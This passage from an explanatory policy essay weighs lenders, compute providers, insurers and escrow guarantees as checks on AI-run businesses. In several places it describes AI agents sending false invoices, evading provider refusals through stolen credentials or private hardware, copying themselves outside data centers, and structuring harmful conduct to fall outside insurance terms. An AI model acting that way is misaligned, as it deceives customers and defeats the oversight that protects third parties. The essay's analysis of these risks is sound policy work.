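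If the collateral's value falls that far, outsiders compete to collect the debt, so the lenders don't need staff to do it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* identifies the main dangers as faulty programs, false price data and problems in the market for seized collateral, none of which has to do with how the borrower behaves.

The person who supplied the collateral does have a reason to watch the agent, but only to avoid losing the $500. That person will often be the agent's owner, who could have supervised it without any loan.

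### Businesses that lenders would miss

The effect of lender oversight on all harm by AI-run businesses depends on how much of that harm comes from borrowers:

fall in total harm = borrowers' share of harm × fall in harm among borrowers

If borrowers cause 30 percent of the harm and lenders reduce it by 40 percent, total harm falls by only 12 percent.

Some businesses don't borrow because their owners supply the money, as at Andon Market. Many other agents work inside ordinary companies, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues against assuming that these agents will need money of their own. A company can give them limited access to its funds, and banks are starting to offer this as a product. For example, Ant International has introduced a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's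 *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). The company's lender may still monitor the company as a whole, but one agent's conduct would be a small part of what the lender sees.

Profitable businesses can also end a lender's oversight by repaying their loans. A shop with $5,000 of spare cash a month could repay a $50,000 loan in less than a year, and the covenants would end with the debt. The lender might therefore stop monitoring the shop just as it became large enough to harm more people.

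Others can change lenders. Suppose one lender requires a shop to have independent customer-service tests that cost $2,400 a year, while a competitor requires none but charges one percentage point more. On a $50,000 loan, the higher rate would add only $500 a year, so even an honest owner would be tempted to switch. This kind of competition has already weakened covenants on large corporate loans. A business could also borrow from a lender in a country with looser rules.

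Businesses that expect to meet strict terms will be more likely to accept them. If a strict lender's borrowers received fewer complaints, that wouldn't prove that its supervision worked, because careful businesses may have been more willing to borrow from it. A lender could test whether supervision works by approving a group of borrowers first and then applying the stricter terms to a random half.

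### Businesses built for crime

The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies with no human controller would prosper "first and most" in criminal and other antisocial activities. Having no people is a large advantage in crime because the police have nobody to arrest. Prison doesn't deter software, which can also copy itself or give up a copy. The advantage is small in lawful business, where a company with people in charge can use the same software.

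LoPucki argues that legal entities make this worse because they give software an identity it can use to trade and build up wealth, while hiding that no person controls it. Most American states registered companies without being able to identify who controlled them. A company could also move quickly to another legal system, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to tighten their rules.

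The argument about relative advantage is convincing, though it doesn't show that such companies would be common. The 2026 trials can't settle the matter. Agents in them earned little or nothing from lawful business, but when one sent strangers false invoices, the company running the trial canceled the invoices. Most known AI-run businesses are lawful, but that would likely be so whether or not LoPucki is right, since criminals don't announce their businesses.

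Covenants would do very little to restrain a criminal AI business, because it wouldn't choose a lender that wanted to read its records. It might borrow from a careless lender and disappear with the money. That risk would give lenders a reason to check identities, but it wouldn't give them any lasting control over the business.

A better reply to LoPucki is that even a criminal company needs services from others, who can refuse to deal with it. Pearson discusses a proposal by Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center to treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a nationality, so any law-abiding provider could turn it away. The law could also make people who trade with an unregistered agent liable for what it does. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that organizations should admit only registered agents.

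Pearson accepts that an agent could get around a refusal by using stolen credentials, finding a provider that ignores the rules, running on privately owned hardware or paying a person to open an account for it. Refusal is meant to make operating outside the system more expensive as more providers comply. This would mainly affect agents that were willing to follow most rules anyway, but it could also prevent a criminal business from growing large.

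Pearson notes that if registration also requires capital, an agent without an owner would first have to earn the money outside the system, unless someone lent it the money. But a loan wouldn't help under a rule like Delaware's, which requires a company's assets to exceed its liabilities by a certain amount. If an agent's company borrowed $50,000, its assets and liabilities would both rise by $50,000, and the difference between them would stay the same.

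### The compute provider as a creditor

A compute provider that bills at the end of the month is a creditor in practice. A shop that uses $2,000 of computing a month owes its provider up to $2,000 before the bill arrives. If the shop doesn't pay, the provider can cut off service without going to court, and the AI agent running the shop stops working. A provider that requires payment in advance isn't lending anything, but it can also cut off service. Compute providers therefore have some influence even over businesses that have never borrowed from a bank.

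*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI agent make payments without human approval, but administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on. The server provider may also be able to see the agent's prompts and replies, including lies to customers that would not appear in a bank record.

However, a provider has little reason as a creditor to stop a harmful business that pays on time. It also earns more when its customers use more computing. An agent that sends 10,000 spam emails may earn the provider more than one that sends ten useful ones, and the research agents that got stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill.

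This conflict may be weaker for a single small shop, because a large provider would hardly notice the loss of $2,000 a month and might worry more about bad publicity. But routine supervision could be expensive. If checking one shop cost $20 a month, checking 100,000 would cost $2 million a month, and most of the benefits would go to people who weren't paying the provider. A provider that also sold goods or services might have a reason to restrict shops that competed with it.

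An owner can also escape this power by running a model at home or moving to another provider. Blycha and colleagues warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without using a data center, which would weaken this power further.

Compute providers also borrow, on a far larger scale. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp estimates that specialist compute providers have borrowed about $35 billion against AI chips and other assets. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a separate company to raise another $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments service the debt. If the payments stop, the lenders can have the chips sold, and Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover any shortfall.

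People run these businesses, so the loans are not loans to autonomous AI businesses. The lenders mainly care whether tenants will pay and what used chips will be worth, since faster chips replace them every two or three years. Lenders have no direct reason to care what agents do with the computing power. A provider with large debts may even be more reluctant to turn away a paying customer.

### Insurers, capital rules and payment guarantees

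Other arrangements also put someone's money at risk when an AI-run business fails, but they protect different people. *Quantifying Trust* proposes an escrow system, the Agentic Risk Standard, as a payment guarantee for people who hire an agent. If the user must hand over money in advance, for instance to exchange currency, an underwriter can charge a premium and promise to repay losses from certain failures. The underwriter may also require collateral from the agent's side.

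The underwriter in the paper's simulation sets its terms as follows:

collateral = s × M

premium = p × (1 − s) × M × (1 + loading)

Here M is the user's money at risk, p is the estimated chance of failure, and s is the share that collateral must cover, which rises with p. The loading covers the underwriter's costs and profit. For a $10,000 job with p at 5 percent, s at 20 percent and a loading of 25 percent, the agent's side puts up $2,000 as collateral and the user pays a $500 premium.

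This could reward careful agents, but only if the underwriter can recognize them. The simulation allows for mistakes by estimating risk as:

p = true risk × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true risk) × false alarm rate

If checks miss 10 percent of failures and wrongly flag 5 percent of successes, an agent that fails 1 percent of the time appears to fail 5.9 percent of the time, and one that fails 10 percent of the time appears to fail 13.5 percent of the time. The second agent is ten times as risky but looks only about twice as risky, so the first gets too little recognition for being careful. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven researchers acknowledge accurate pricing will be the real bottleneck. Two of them also work at t54, which has a commercial interest in the standard.

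| Arrangement | Who bears the harm | What is watched | When action comes | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Outsiders, unless the harm reduces repayment | Cash, debts and collateral | Before a payment or after a breach | The lender |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, up to a limit | Safety practices and past claims | Before cover starts, at renewal and after a claim | Injured outsiders, if the policy covers the harm |
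| Minimum capital rule | The owner, up to the capital left in the business | Assets, debts and cash | At the start and at later tests | Creditors generally, including lenders |
| Payment guarantee | The underwriter and the agent's side, up to a limit | Whether the agent did the job | Before money is released and after a failure | The user who paid |

Suppose an AI-run shop sells a $60 heater that starts a fire and does $100,000 of damage to a neighbor's apartment. A payment guarantee might refund the buyer's $60. A capital rule that kept $50,000 in the business would cover at most half of the neighbor's loss, and less if suppliers or a secured lender also had claims. A liability policy with a $100,000 limit could cover the whole loss.

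The insurer therefore has the strongest reason to prevent the fire. In the earlier example, a shop with few assets had no financial reason to pay $5,000 for product testing. An insurer that covered the full loss would save $10,000 on average from the tests, so it could require them or cut the premium by more than they cost.

Insurance also has weaknesses. A capable agent could shed its claims history. It could also, as Pearson points out, study the policy and keep its harmful conduct outside the terms, leaving victims with nothing. Capital rules avoid some of these problems because they don't require anyone to predict accidents, but too high a minimum would push businesses toward places without the rule.

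Insurance would not reach every business either, unless something made it compulsory. Pearson suggests that agents might need insurance before they can buy computing, which would include businesses that never borrow. Lenders could help by checking that a policy is in force, since many loan agreements already require insurance. But on their own, lenders would care more about a policy that replaces a shop's stock after a fire than one that pays the neighbor for fire damage.
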